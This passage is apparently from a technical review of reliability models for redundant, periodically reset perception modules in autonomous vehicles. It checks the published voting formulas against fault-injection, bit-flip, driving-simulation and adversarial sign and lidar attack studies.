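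Detectors from the same family shared many errors. Three versions of YOLO were all wrong on 13.1 percent of objects, compared with 5.4 percent for three detectors of different designs (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD). This matters for the driving tests by Wen and colleagues, which used the small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5. Using five detectors with one camera gave higher coverage (95.6 percent) than using one detector with five cameras (90.3 percent).

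Better coverage did not guarantee better output. Nagao and Machida also scored each vote by mean average precision, the standard measure for detectors, which runs from 0 to 1. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Under majority voting, the best of the 35 possible teams of three scored 0.571. A team of four that needed only two votes scored 0.609.

### The state table and an extra factor

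The 2025 paper gives a score for each state of the three-module system. The first four rows, where all three modules are running, matter most because modules restart so quickly that the system is almost always in one of those states.

| Healthy, compromised, non-operational | Published score |
|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.989 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.882 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.816 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0.927 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.977 |
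| (1, 1, 1) | 0.944 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.911 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.937 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.760 |

All nine scores follow from the printed formulas, so the table holds calculated values and does not test the formulas against a working voter.

In the fourth row, three compromised modules score 0.927, well above the 0.882 for two healthy modules and one compromised module. This is odd, because replacing the two healthy modules with compromised ones should not improve a majority vote.

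The cause is in the formula. In its background section, the paper gives an earlier result by Ege, Eyler and Karakas for three versions with the same error rate, as equation 1:

F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p

F is the probability that at least two of the three modules are wrong. Both modules in a given pair are wrong with probability αp, and the third is then right with probability 1 − α. There are three such pairs, which gives the first term. The second term is the probability that all three are wrong.

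The formula that the paper uses for the state (3, 0, 0) is different:

F = [3αp(1 − α) + α²]p

Here p stands outside the bracket as well as inside, so the first term contains p². It looks as though someone moved p out of the sum but left it in the first term. The formula for (0, 3, 0) has the same extra factor, with p′ in place of p. With p = 0.0629, p′ = 0.2404 and α = 0.370, the calculations are:

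| State | Printed formula | Equation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | F = (0.0440 + 0.1369) × 0.0629 = 0.0114, score 0.989 | F = 0.0440 + 0.0086 = 0.0526, score 0.947 |
| (0, 3, 0) | F = (0.1681 + 0.1369) × 0.2404 = 0.0733, score 0.927 | F = 0.1681 + 0.0329 = 0.2010, score 0.799 |

Both the published version and the preprint include the extra factor, and their state tables are identical. The preprint gives α as 0.444, but its table fits 0.370, the value in the published version.

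Machida's handwriting data can be used to check which formula is right. His three classifiers have an average error rate of 0.0233 and, with the 2025 definition, an average α of 0.367. From these averages, equation 1 predicts 193 majority-vote errors in 10,000 digits, exactly the number calculated from the measured overlaps. The formula with the extra factor predicts 35. The exact match is partly luck, since equation 1 uses averages for three unequal classifiers, but rounding cannot explain the more than fivefold difference between the two predictions.

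The printed score for three healthy modules, 0.9886, happens to equal the score that independent errors would give, 1 − (3p² − 2p³). For that state, the extra factor cancels the effect of shared errors that the formula is supposed to include. With equation 1, voting among three healthy classifiers achieves a fifth of the gain that independent errors would give, close to the 18 percent for Machida's digits.

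Without proactive resets, and with modules becoming compromised one at a time, the system spends almost exactly a quarter of its time in each of the first four states. The published result is therefore the plain average of their scores:

(0.9886 + 0.8815 + 0.8159 + 0.9267) / 4 = 0.903

With equation 1 for the first and last states, it becomes

(0.9474 + 0.8815 + 0.8159 + 0.7990) / 4 = 0.861

The correction removes more than three-quarters of the advantage over a single module, which scores 0.848.

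### The mixed states are too pessimistic

The formulas for the two mixed states have a different problem, and it works in the opposite direction. For two healthy modules and one compromised, the printed error probability is

F = αp + α(p + p′)(1 − (p + p′)/2)

If α is 1, the two healthy modules make exactly the same errors, so they always agree and the compromised module can never change the result. The score should then be 1 − p, or 0.937, but the formula gives 0.680. The last bracket wrongly treats the remaining module's errors as independent of the other two modules' errors, although the rest of the formula assumes that they overlap.

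The problem is smaller at α = 0.370 but still there. Under the model's terms, the two healthy modules are both wrong on 2.3 percent of images, and each healthy module is wrong together with the compromised one on 5.6 percent. These three shares add up to 13.5 percent, but that sum counts three times any image that all three modules misread, so the share with at least two errors is 13.5 percent minus twice the share that all three misread. The latter share must be at least 1.6 percent, because a healthy module misreads only 6.3 percent of images, while its two overlaps add up to 7.9 percent. The system error is therefore at most about 10.3 percent and the score at least 0.897, which means the published 0.882 is lower than the model's inputs allow.

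The same reasoning puts both mixed states between 0.897 and 0.911, whereas the paper gives 0.882 and 0.816. With these values for the mixed states and equation 1 for the other two, the three-module system scores between 0.885 and 0.892 without proactive resets. Correcting the extra factor alone gives 0.861, so correcting both problems brings the score closer to the published 0.903.

### One, two and three modules

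The main results of the 2025 paper, with the default inputs and a reset every 300 seconds, are:

| Modules | Without proactive resets | With proactive resets |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Solving the three-module net by hand with the printed scores gives a reliability of 0.954 with resets, close to the published 0.953. Using equation 1 lowers this to about 0.925, and correcting the mixed states as well gives 0.932 to 0.936. These corrections reduce the three-module system's advantage over a single module with resets from the published three percentage points to between 0.5 and 1.5.

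Two modules beat three in both columns because the two-module voter can skip. When one module is right and the other wrong, the voter outputs nothing, and the formula counts a success. Wen and colleagues give this explanation themselves. The formulas also make it possible to count the skips. Two modules with average error rate m are both wrong on αm of the inputs and both right on 1 − (2 − α)m. Without proactive resets, m is 0.152, and the outputs divide as follows, using equation 1 but the published mixed-state scores for three modules:

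| Modules | Correct | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Two | 75.3% | 5.6% | 19.1% |
| Three | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0% |

The two-module system skips almost one output in five. If a skip counted as a failure, the system's reliability would fall from 0.944 to 0.753, below that of a single module. With proactive resets, it would fall from 0.967 to about 0.86, compared with 0.920 for a single module. The two-module system can't outperform a single module on this measure, whatever the inputs, because a system that needs two modules to agree can't be right more often than its average member.

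The comparison therefore reflects the difference in voting rules as much as the difference in the number of modules. If three modules also skipped whenever they disagreed, they would output an error only when all three were wrong. Their score would be 1 − α²p, which is 0.991 when all are healthy and 0.967 when all are compromised, compared with 0.977 and 0.911 for two modules. Under the same rule, adding a third module improves the score but causes even more skips.

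The two-module system may suit a car that can coast for a tenth of a second until the next frame. For a car that has to react to every frame, the relevant figure is the share of correct outputs. Neither number accounts for runs of skips, which a limit on consecutive skips is meant to prevent. The model scores each input separately, but difficult inputs come in runs, since a sign that is hard to read in one frame is usually hard to read in the next.

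### Four modules against six

The main result of Mendonça and colleagues in 2023 was a reliability of 0.823 for four modules without proactive resets (rejuvenation) and 0.935 for six modules with them. They attribute the improvement of about 13 percent to rejuvenation, but the number of modules and the voting threshold also differ between the two systems.

The paper's formulas can be used to separate the effect of proactive resets from that of the two additional modules. Without resets, the six-module system would score about 0.76, less than the four-module system. It would spend half its time with every module compromised, and that state scores only 0.656 with the default p′ of 0.5. Resets raise the six-module score to 0.935, a larger gain than the published comparison suggests.

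The four-module result also contains a small counting error. When all four modules are compromised, the voter outputs an error if three or four of them are wrong. There are four ways to choose which three are wrong, but the formula in the appendix has a coefficient of 3. With the correct coefficient, the state's score falls from 0.75 to 0.6875. The system spends about half its time in that state, so its reliability falls from 0.823 to about 0.79.

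Even the corrected figure depends on how the model treats skips. Four compromised modules with p′ = 0.5 give a correct output 31 percent of the time, a wrong one 31 percent of the time and no output, a skip, the remaining 38 percent. The paper's reason for using 0.5 is that a compromised module's outputs become random, but a random guess among dozens of traffic signs would be wrong far more than half the time.

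### Which inputs matter most

Both teams varied one input at a time and kept the rest at their default values.

| Input | Range | Reported effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| α (2025) | 0.1 to 1 | Without proactive resets, falls by about 13% for two modules and 26% for three |
| p′ (2025) | 0.1 to 0.6 | Without proactive resets, falls by 27% for one module and by more than 10% for the others |
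| Length of a reset (2025) | up to 3 s | Almost none |
| α (2023) | 0.1 to 1 | Falls by 1.5% for four modules and 6.6% for six |
| p (2023) | 0.01 to 0.2 | Falls by 5% for four modules and 13% for six |

Wen and colleagues obtain a reliability of 0.995 for three modules with resets and 0.996 for two when α = 0.1, p = 0.01 and p′ = 0.1. Better and more diverse models would thus nearly close the gap between the two systems.

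The 26 percent fall for three modules is too large. At α = 1, all modules of the same kind make the same errors, so the vote is right whenever the majority's shared answer is right. Reliability should then equal that of a single module, 0.848, but the formulas give 0.72 because of the problem with the mixed states.

The extra factor also explains another strange result. In the 2025 paper, the reliability of three modules without proactive resets falls as the mean time to compromise increases, and starts to rise only after about 1,000 seconds, so faster attacks make the system more reliable over that range. Wen and colleagues suggest that the modules become compromised quickly and stay compromised for a long time before they recover. The scores suggest a simpler explanation. When compromise takes only 100 seconds, all three modules are compromised nearly all the time, and the printed formula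 gives that state a generous score of 0.927. Slower attacks move the system into the mixed states, which have lower scores. With equation 1, the dip disappears, and reliability rises steadily from 0.80 at 100 seconds to 0.84 at 1,000 and 0.86 at 1,523.

The range for p′ also has an unstated upper limit of 0.37, above which the fixed α makes compromised modules share fewer errors than independent modules would. At p′ = 0.6, two independent modules are both wrong on 36 percent of inputs, but the formula gives 22 percent. Severe damage therefore probably affects systems with several modules more than the paper reports.

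### When resets stop helping

A reset lowers a module's error rate from p′ to p. As p approaches p′, this benefit disappears, but the module still spends time offline. With p′ at 0.24, Wen and colleagues find that resets help across the whole range of p up to 0.23, though only marginally above 0.20. For a single module, a reset every 300 seconds does more harm than good only if p and p′ differ by less than about 0.3 percentage points. If resets restore a module as fully and as quickly as the model assumes, they are worthwhile for almost any noticeable rise in its error rate.

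The other thresholds in the two papers compare systems that differ in more than resets, so they do not show where resets alone stop helping. In the 2025 results, one module with resets outperforms three without them when p is below 0.10. Using equation 1 instead of the formula with the extra factor moves this threshold to about 0.18. Two modules without resets outperform three with them when p is above 0.13, but this result again depends on counting skips as successes.

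In the 2023 results, a four-module system without resets is more reliable than a six-module system with them when the mean time to compromise is below 525 seconds or above 6,000. The resets happen every 600 seconds, which is too late if an attacker needs less than 525 seconds, and they have little to repair if compromise takes hours. The four-module system is also more reliable when p′ is below 0.3. The paper concludes that resets are beneficial only above that value, but the threshold depends heavily on how the model treats errors in compromised modules.

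### Whether compromised modules share errors

Mendonça and colleagues (2023) assume that healthy modules share errors and compromised ones do not, because faults make a compromised module's outputs random. A 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, who include Mendonça and both 2023 co-authors, applies the same α to healthy and compromised modules. Neither paper tests its assumption separately.

Under the 2023 assumption, four compromised modules can score higher than four healthy ones. With the default inputs, four healthy modules, each wrong 8 percent of the time, score 0.95 together. Four compromised modules, each wrong 24 percent of the time, the rate that Wen and colleagues later measured, would score 0.954 even with the corrected coefficient. This happens because the compromised modules make independent errors and the healthy ones do not, and it is why resets appear harmful when p′ is low.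 Independence also removes α from the formula for the state where the system spends half its time, so α has little effect on the four-module result.

Damage seems unlikely to make modules more diverse in this way. A classifier with one corrupted weight is still more likely to misread a dirty sign than a clean one, and it probably still makes most of the errors it made before the damage. The fault would therefore add new errors to the ones it already shared with other modules.

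The 2025 assumption errs in another direction, by overstating how often a healthy module and a compromised one are wrong together. It puts that probability at α(p + p′)/2, or 5.6 percent. The healthy module is wrong only 6.3 percent of the time, so the compromised module would have to be wrong on 89 percent of the inputs that the healthy one gets wrong. If the two modules' errors were independent, that figure would be 24 percent. A single α can't describe all three kinds of pair, and a better model would use separate values for two healthy modules, two compromised modules and a mixed pair.

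How much the compromised modules' errors overlap depends on what compromised them. Particle strikes in separate memories should add largely unrelated errors. An attacker who takes over all three modules through the same framework can make them give the same wrong answer, and some altered images fool several models at once. With p′ at 0.240, three compromised modules have a reliability of 0.854 if their errors are independent, 0.799 if α is 0.370 and 0.760 if their errors are identical.

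## Fault injection and simulated driving: what compromised modules do

The values of p, p′ and α in the last section come from one experiment with photographs of traffic signs. In two further studies, the same researchers drove a simulated car with damaged detectors. All three experiments use fault injection, in which researchers deliberately damage a network and record what changes.

### One changed weight in each classifier

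Wen and colleagues trained three image networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and ran them on its 12,630 test images. They then used PyTorchFI, an open-source fault-injection tool, to overwrite one weight in an early layer of each network with a random value between −10 and 30, and ran the same images again.

| Network | Errors when healthy | Errors after damage | Increase |
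|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.0% | 24.5% | 6.1 times |
| ResNet50 | 7.9% | 22.8% | 2.9 times |
| LeNet | 7.0% | 24.9% | 3.6 times |
| Average | 6.3% (p) | 24.0% (p′) | 3.8 times |

The three damaged networks have similar error rates because the researchers chose random seeds that gave this result (5 for AlexNet, 183 for LeNet and 34 for ResNet50). A seed is the starting number of the random generator. It determines which weight an injection changes and the weight's new value, and therefore how much the injection affects the network. The value p′ = 0.240 is therefore partly a design choice. The paper gives no results for other seeds, so it doesn't show how many injections barely affect a classifier and how many ruin it.

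That spread matters because the reliability model has to account for harmless faults. If every fault counts as a compromise, p′ should be an average over all faults, including the harmless ones. If only harmful faults count, p′ is higher but the mean time to compromise is longer. Combining a p′ measured only on harmful faults with a mean time to compromise that counts every fault would exaggerate the damage.

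Wen and colleagues ran all six networks on the same images in this experiment, so they could also have calculated the separate values of α needed for healthy, damaged and mixed pairs, but the paper reports only the average.

### Driving with damaged detectors

In the 2024 driving study, Wen and colleagues tested each line-up of detectors in ten runs on one short route in CARLA, leaving the damage in place throughout each run. The table compares the number of runs that ended in a collision with the traffic-sign scores that the 2025 formulas give for the same system states.

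| Healthy, compromised, non-operational | Published score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.937 | 0 of 30 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.760 | 27 of 30 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.977 | 0 of 10 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.944 | 13 of 20 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.911 | 9 of 10 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.989 | 0 of 10 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.882 | 0 of 20 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.816 | 12 of 20 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0.927 | 8 of 10 |

The scores predict the collisions poorly. With three compromised detectors, the score is 0.927 and the vehicle crashed in eight of ten runs, while with two healthy detectors and one compromised, the score is 0.882 and the vehicle never crashed. The extra factor in the printed formula explains part of this mismatch. Without it, the score for three compromised detectors drops to 0.799, the second lowest in the table.

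The paper describes one damaged version of each detector, so the 27 collisions in 30 runs come from only three damaged networks. All 20 runs with a mixed pair used the same damaged detector, the medium-sized version of YOLOv5.

The line-ups with one compromised module out of three combined the small and medium detectors with a damaged copy of one of them. In a car with a small, a medium and a large detector, a compromised medium detector would be a different network from both healthy ones. A damaged copy probably shares more mistakes with its original than with a different network, so these runs may not show how often two healthy detectors would outvote a compromised third in such a car.

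The papers' "collision rate" is the share of frames in which the car is in collision, not the share of runs with a crash. One of the mixed pairs has a collision rate of 54.6 percent, from crashes in six runs out of ten.

### Why the pair crashed and the single detector did not

According to the formulas, a healthy module does slightly better with a compromised partner (0.944) than alone (0.937). But in the simulator, the car crashed in 13 of 20 runs with such a pair and in none of 30 runs with a single healthy detector.

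The scores use error rates from sign classifiers, because the researchers did not report p and p′ for the detectors in the car. Values measured on those detectors would not remove the conflict. A pair that has to agree outputs an error only when both modules are wrong, which cannot happen more often than the healthy module is wrong. The pair's output reliability is therefore at least as high as the healthy module's alone, whatever the values of p and p′.

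The conflict comes from counting skipped outputs as successes. With the traffic-sign figures, the mixed pair is correct on 75 percent of images and gives no output on 19 percent, whereas the healthy module alone is correct on 94 percent. If only correct outputs count as successes, the single module ranks first, as it does in the crash results.

The timing of the crashes also suggests that skipped outputs were the problem. A run lasted about 680 frames, and cars with mixed pairs first crashed around frame 65 on average. Cars with a single damaged detector first crashed later, between frames 89 and 119. When the pair disagreed, the car kept its speed, whereas a single damaged detector presumably still detected the vehicle ahead some of the time.

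The harm from missing information also depends on what the car is doing. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on NVIDIA Jetson computers, which are small machines for vehicles and robots, and connected them to the CARLA simulator. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing because the computer is real and only the road is simulated. The tests dropped a fixed share of camera frames and recorded how often the car completed its manoeuvre.

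| Camera frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Taking a sharp curve | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

The cameras delivered ten frames per second, so a 10 percent loss means about one missing frame per second. This loss had little effect on a car following another vehicle, but overtaking failed almost half the time. The mixed pair above would give no output for 19 percent of inputs, nearly twice the largest loss in these tests.

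A dropped camera frame differs slightly from a skipped vote because the loss occurs before perception, not after it. Even so, the results are evidence against giving a skipped output a fixed value in a reliability formula. A model could instead use a separate penalty for each manoeuvre, or report correct, wrong and skipped outputs separately so that their weights can be determined in a driving simulation.

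### Forty runs with resets and forty without

In their 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues used eight routes, two in each of four simulated towns. On the compressed timescale described earlier, each run lasted about 30 seconds and a module became compromised after 8 seconds on average, a figure the researchers scaled down from recorded drives. The system restarted stopped modules in every run. Without proactive resets, the car hit another vehicle in 33 of 40 runs, including at least three of the five on every route. With a reset every 3 seconds, it hit no vehicles in 40 runs.

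The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The remaining risk with resets is less certain, because zero collisions in 40 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 7 percent per run. At this experiment's accelerated fault rate, that would mean one collision every seven minutes.

Without proactive resets, the car crashed in 83 percent of runs. This high rate largely follows from the choice of 8 seconds as the average time between one module becoming compromised and the next. At that pace, ignoring modules that stop and restart in the meantime, a second module would be compromised within 30 seconds in about 89 percent of runs, leaving the system without a healthy majority.

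The simulation also had a two-thirds chance of resetting a compromised module, whereas the mathematical model chooses at random, which gives a single compromised module a one-third chance. With a reset every 3 seconds, a compromised module waits about 3 seconds for its own reset under the simulation's rule and 7.5 seconds under the random one. A second module becomes compromised before that reset in about 28 percent of cases under the simulation's rule and 49 percent under the random one. The paper reports no driving runs with the random rule, so the 40 collision-free runs don't show how well it would work.

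By the same estimate, the system briefly lost its healthy majority in around half of the 40 runs with resets, but the car never crashed. A brief loss of the majority therefore seems much less dangerous than the permanent damage in the 2024 study, where having two of three detectors compromised led to crashes in 12 of 20 runs. The reliability formulas score each input separately, so they cannot represent this difference.

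To study the reset interval, the researchers made five runs with each setting on one route. They recorded no collisions with resets every 3 seconds, one with resets every 5 seconds, two with 7 and three with 9, compared with four without proactive resets. Collisions increased with the interval, as expected, but five runs per setting are very few. If the interval made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the 3-second and 9-second settings would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

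### What a real bit flip does to a weight

Wen and colleagues intend the injected weights to represent both attacks and accidental faults such as bit flips, but the sizes of the injected values are a poor match for accidental flips. A network's weights are usually 32-bit numbers, most of them much smaller than 1. If a weight is 0.05, flipping any one of 31 of its bits gives a value between −0.05 and 0.8. Flipping the remaining bit, the highest in the exponent, gives about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

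The same gap exists for any ordinary weight smaller than 2, because a single flip produces either another number smaller than 2 or an astronomically large one. If the tool draws its values evenly, 90 percent of those between −10 and 30 fall into the gap, as do 99 percent of those between −100 and 300, the range used in the driving studies. Most real flips would probably be milder than the injected faults, and a few would be far more extreme.

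Faults in a processor's circuits have other patterns. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) draws on a campaign of more than three million simulator hours. Most of the errors that flipped bits flipped more than one. Other faults set results to zero, infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result. The errors also followed regular patterns across the chip's parallel calculations. An experiment that changes one weight reproduces none of these features.

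Some of these faults would never lead to state C, because a simple check can detect an infinite or undefined result and the system can then restart the module immediately. Such a fault takes the module straight from healthy to non-operational, a path that the Petri net lacks. Resets help less against a brief fault in a calculation, which may be over by the next frame, than against a flipped weight, which stays in memory until the module reloads.

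Error-correcting memory stops many of the remaining faults. The standard type can repair one flipped bit in a memory word but can only detect two. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore studied double flips in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, using 60-second drives in the CARLA simulator. Two flips at random places in the network caused no accidents, and the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in only 0.5 percent of runs. Flipping bits selected for maximum harm was far more dangerous.

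However, the random flips changed only the signs of weights, so the test did not cover the exponent bits, where a flip can do the most damage. If the memory reports a detected double flip and the system reloads the module, the fault causes a short interruption and no lasting compromise.

### From a flipped bit to the path of the car

In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) traced how single bit flips in a network's weights affect the vehicle's movement. They estimated that simulating a drive for every possible fault would take about 264,000 hours. Their method, TIARA, reduces this about 40-fold by first testing every fault on a few still images and then simulating drives only for the worst faults.

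Hegde and colleagues injected faults into YOLOP, a network that finds vehicles, drivable road and lane lines in the same image. They flipped the most significant bit of each of its 7.94 million weights, one at a time. They used three images from each of nine scenes: a straight road, a bend and a road with another vehicle, each by day, at night and in rain. For each fault, they measured how far the network's estimate of the lane centre moved. The largest shift was 4 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres in the bend and 1.3 metres with another vehicle present.

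Faults in layers 15 to 33 never changed the estimate, and about 41 percent of randomly placed faults fall in those layers. But some of those layers mainly detect vehicles and drivable road. A fault there may not affect lane keeping but still make the network miss a car, so the 41 percent figure does not apply to the vehicle detectors in the CARLA studies.

In the second step, the researchers took the 1,000 worst faults for each scene and simulated 23 seconds of automatic lane centring at 12 km/h. The car left its lane twice by day, three times at night and nine times in rain. The paper reports critical failures in 0.2 to 0.9 percent of cases, which matches two and nine in 1,000. But each condition included three scenes, so if the counts cover all 3,000 drives, the rates are 0.07 to 0.3 percent.

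The steering controller corrected most perception errors before the car left its lane. Milder effects were much more common than lane departures. At night with another vehicle present, 66 percent of the worst faults had a critical effect on sideways acceleration, which the researchers define as more than 1.5 times the normal value. They expect more failures at higher speeds.

For comparison, Hegde and colleagues injected 1,692 faults into randomly chosen weights and simulated daytime drives. The share of these faults with a critical effect on sideways acceleration was 0.17 percent on the straight road, 0.18 percent in the bend and 1.53 percent with another vehicle. The steering angle figures are harder to interpret because, in the bend, 55 percent of the random faults had a critical effect, but only 0.5 percent of the 1,000 worst faults did in the earlier test. The two results presumably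 use different thresholds.

The researchers repeated ten of the selected faults with the network running on a real vehicle computer. The car left its lane twice, as it had in the pure simulation. This suggests the simulator is reliable, though ten faults are a small sample.

The share of harmful faults links the hardware fault rate to the mean time to compromise. If 1.53 percent of flips in the most significant bit of a weight compromise a module, a mean time to compromise of 1,523 seconds would require one such flip every 23 seconds. A car's other software could hardly run on memory that unreliable, so random bit flips must compromise modules far less often than in the reliability models. Injection experiments cannot supply the actual rate, because the researchers decide when each fault occurs. Estimating it requires measured fault rates for the vehicle's memory and processor.

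Random faults may also do less harm in perception than in other parts of the driving software. Yuan and Kurdahi compared the effects of one, three and five bit flips in the perception, planning and control programs. Faults in perception reduced the share of completed manoeuvres least, and faults in control reduced it most, since nothing after the control program can correct its commands. A three-state model of perception alone leaves out the more damaging faults in planning and control.

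### Replication and restarts in Apollo

In *Toward resilient autonomous driving* (2023), Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp added replication and restarts to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Völp also co-authored the perception models. The team ran three copies of the control module, which turns a planned path into steering, braking and throttle commands, and made one copy output random noise. The car stayed on a stable path during a two-minute simulated drive through ten busy intersections. The voter skipped fewer than 0.05 percent of votes and added 2 milliseconds of delay.

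This was an easy test for a voter, because random noise rarely matches another output. A damaged detector that makes the same mistakes as the others would be much harder to outvote. The three copies also ran the same software, so a design error would have affected all of them.

The researchers judged that replicating the perception module would take too much memory. One copy used 6.7 GiB of graphics memory, so three would need about 20 GiB, whereas the control module used only 0.07 GiB of ordinary memory. They restarted the perception module instead, which took 3.7 seconds, more than seven times the half-second used in the 2025 reliability model.

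Apollo already predicts other road users' movements up to 8 seconds ahead, and the modified system used stored predictions while perception restarted. In a predictable scene, the restart did not disrupt the car's driving. When the restart began one second before a busy intersection, a check of the scene's predictability rejected the stored data, and the car stopped until perception returned. Lucchetti and colleagues state that they did not evaluate this part thoroughly and that a full recovery works only in fairly predictable conditions, such as straight lanes with light traffic.

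If a restart takes 3.7 seconds, the reliability of a single module reset every 300 seconds drops from 0.920 to about 0.910, and the best reset interval rises from about 90 seconds to about 245. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 50 metres during each restart. The effect on the 2025 driving experiment would be greater, because the system could not complete a reset every 3 seconds. If it began each reset as soon as the last one ended, one of the three detectors would always be offline. A small detector such as YOLOv5 may reload much faster than Apollo's whole perception module, but the researchers estimated the half-second restart time rather than measuring it.

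### Ageing over longer runs

These drives are too short to show whether perception software ages or how quickly. The CARLA drives last about 30 to 60 seconds, the TIARA drives 23 seconds and the Apollo drive two minutes, but software ageing can take hours or days to have an effect.

Ageing might not follow the path from healthy to compromised to non-operational. A detector that leaks memory could slow down until it misses its deadlines, without making more errors. Researchers could test this by running an undamaged detector for several days on a repeating set of labelled images and recording its error rate, response time and memory use. A rising error rate would support the three-state path. If only the response time rose, the model would need a direct path from healthy to non-operational, with a delay that depends on how long the module has been running.

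## Adversarial testing: which model inputs attack studies can supply

Attackers can cause perception errors by changing what the sensors receive or by changing the module itself. Wen and colleagues include both kinds of attack in their fault model, but only a change to the module fits the compromised state (C). If a printed patch makes a module misread a stop sign, the errors end when the sign is out of view, and a freshly loaded copy of the module would misread the same sign. The 2025 paper claims only that resets work against certain faults and attacks, such as flipped bits in memory and flaws in machine-learning frameworks.

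### Attacks on the input and attacks on the module

Some attacks fall between the two kinds because perception software stores its detections. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign recognition systems of four car models from 2023 and 2024. They showed a real sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A fake sign could therefore affect such a car after the sign is removed. A reset would probably delete the fake sign from memory, along with any real ones.

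Robots can have a similar problem when estimating their own position. According to the review *SoK* (2022), almost all studies of lidar spoofing (sending false laser signals to a lidar) had concerned outdoor autonomous vehicles. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing of a lidar-equipped robot's self-positioning system during long-distance travel. If a robot works out each position from the previous one, an error can persist after the false signals stop, and reloading the software does not restore the correct position.

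*SoK* (2025), a later review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, also lists lidar spoofing that slows object detection. If this made a module miss its deadlines, the system would treat it as non-operational (N) and restart it, but the module would be just as slow until the attack ended.

| Attack | What changes | When the errors end | What a reload does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched sign or false lidar signals | Sensor data | When the false input ends | Nothing |
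| Fake sign that the car remembers | Stored data | When the car passes the spot | Probably clears it, along with real signs |
| Corrupted weights | The module | When the module reloads | Repairs the module until the attacker succeeds again |
| Exploited software | The module, and possibly the whole computer | When a reload removes the intruder | Helps if the intruder controls only the module |

The last two rows fit state C. A three-state model could treat the others as a temporary condition of the environment that affects every exposed module at once. In the Petri net, this would take one extra token that moves between "clear" and "under attack", and that resets cannot move. If an attack lasts for an average time D and the average gap between attacks is A, the system is under attack for a share q = D/(A + D) of the time. Its expected reliability is then

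E[R] = (1 − q) × R_clear + q × R_attack

R_clear is the reliability that the existing model gives, and R_attack uses error rates and an α measured during attacks.

Even this average can understate the danger of brief attacks on sensors, so the number of attacks per hour is more informative than the share of time under attack. If an attack hides a pedestrian for four seconds once every 100 hours, the car is under attack for about 0.001 percent of the time, and its average reliability falls by no more than about 0.00001.

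### Error rates under attack

The reliability models need the probability that one output is wrong, but an attack on a sign has one success rate per camera frame and another per sign. Wang and colleagues printed three published attacks that hide stop signs and tested them outdoors against six research detectors. On average, the detectors missed the sign in 39 percent of frames. A car that remembers signs needs to recognise a stop sign only once on its approach, so the attack has to work all the way. If the approach has m stages and the attack succeeds in a share f of the frames in each, the researchers estimate the following probabilities:

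- hiding a real sign for the whole approach: f^m
- making a fake sign appear at least once: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and five stages, the first probability is 3 percent and the second is 97 percent. For the six research detectors, this reasoning lowers the success rate for hiding a sign from 39 percent per frame to 13 percent per sign. The formula assumes that the stages are independent, so the true rate per sign is higher than 13 percent if an attack that works at one distance tends to work at the next.

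The error rate also changes with distance, so a single p′ cannot describe both near and far signs. One of the attacks, tested on a detector whose inner workings the attacker knew, hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

Commercial cars resisted these attacks much better. Wang and colleagues made two versions of each attack for stop signs and for speed limit signs. Two of the four cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The attacks succeeded in all three runs for two combinations, both involving the same car's stop-sign reader, and never succeeded for the other 28. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52 percent when they transferred the attacks to other models.

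The researchers drove at 5 mph in sunshine. Three failed attacks in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent. The researchers suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason the attacks failed, but this explanation does not fit the results for individual cars well. The one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car that was fooled has one. In these tests, the error rate under attack was either 0 or 1 for each combination of car and attack, so the overall average of 6.7 percent does not match any of them.

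The best evidence for lidar comes from tests on a real car at driving speed. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed spoofing equipment beside a private road and tried to hide a pedestrian from a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. They made four drives at each speed. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian, and its attack columns are for 60 km/h. The shares are correct only if the published success rates count every miss as a success, which this report assumes.

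| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

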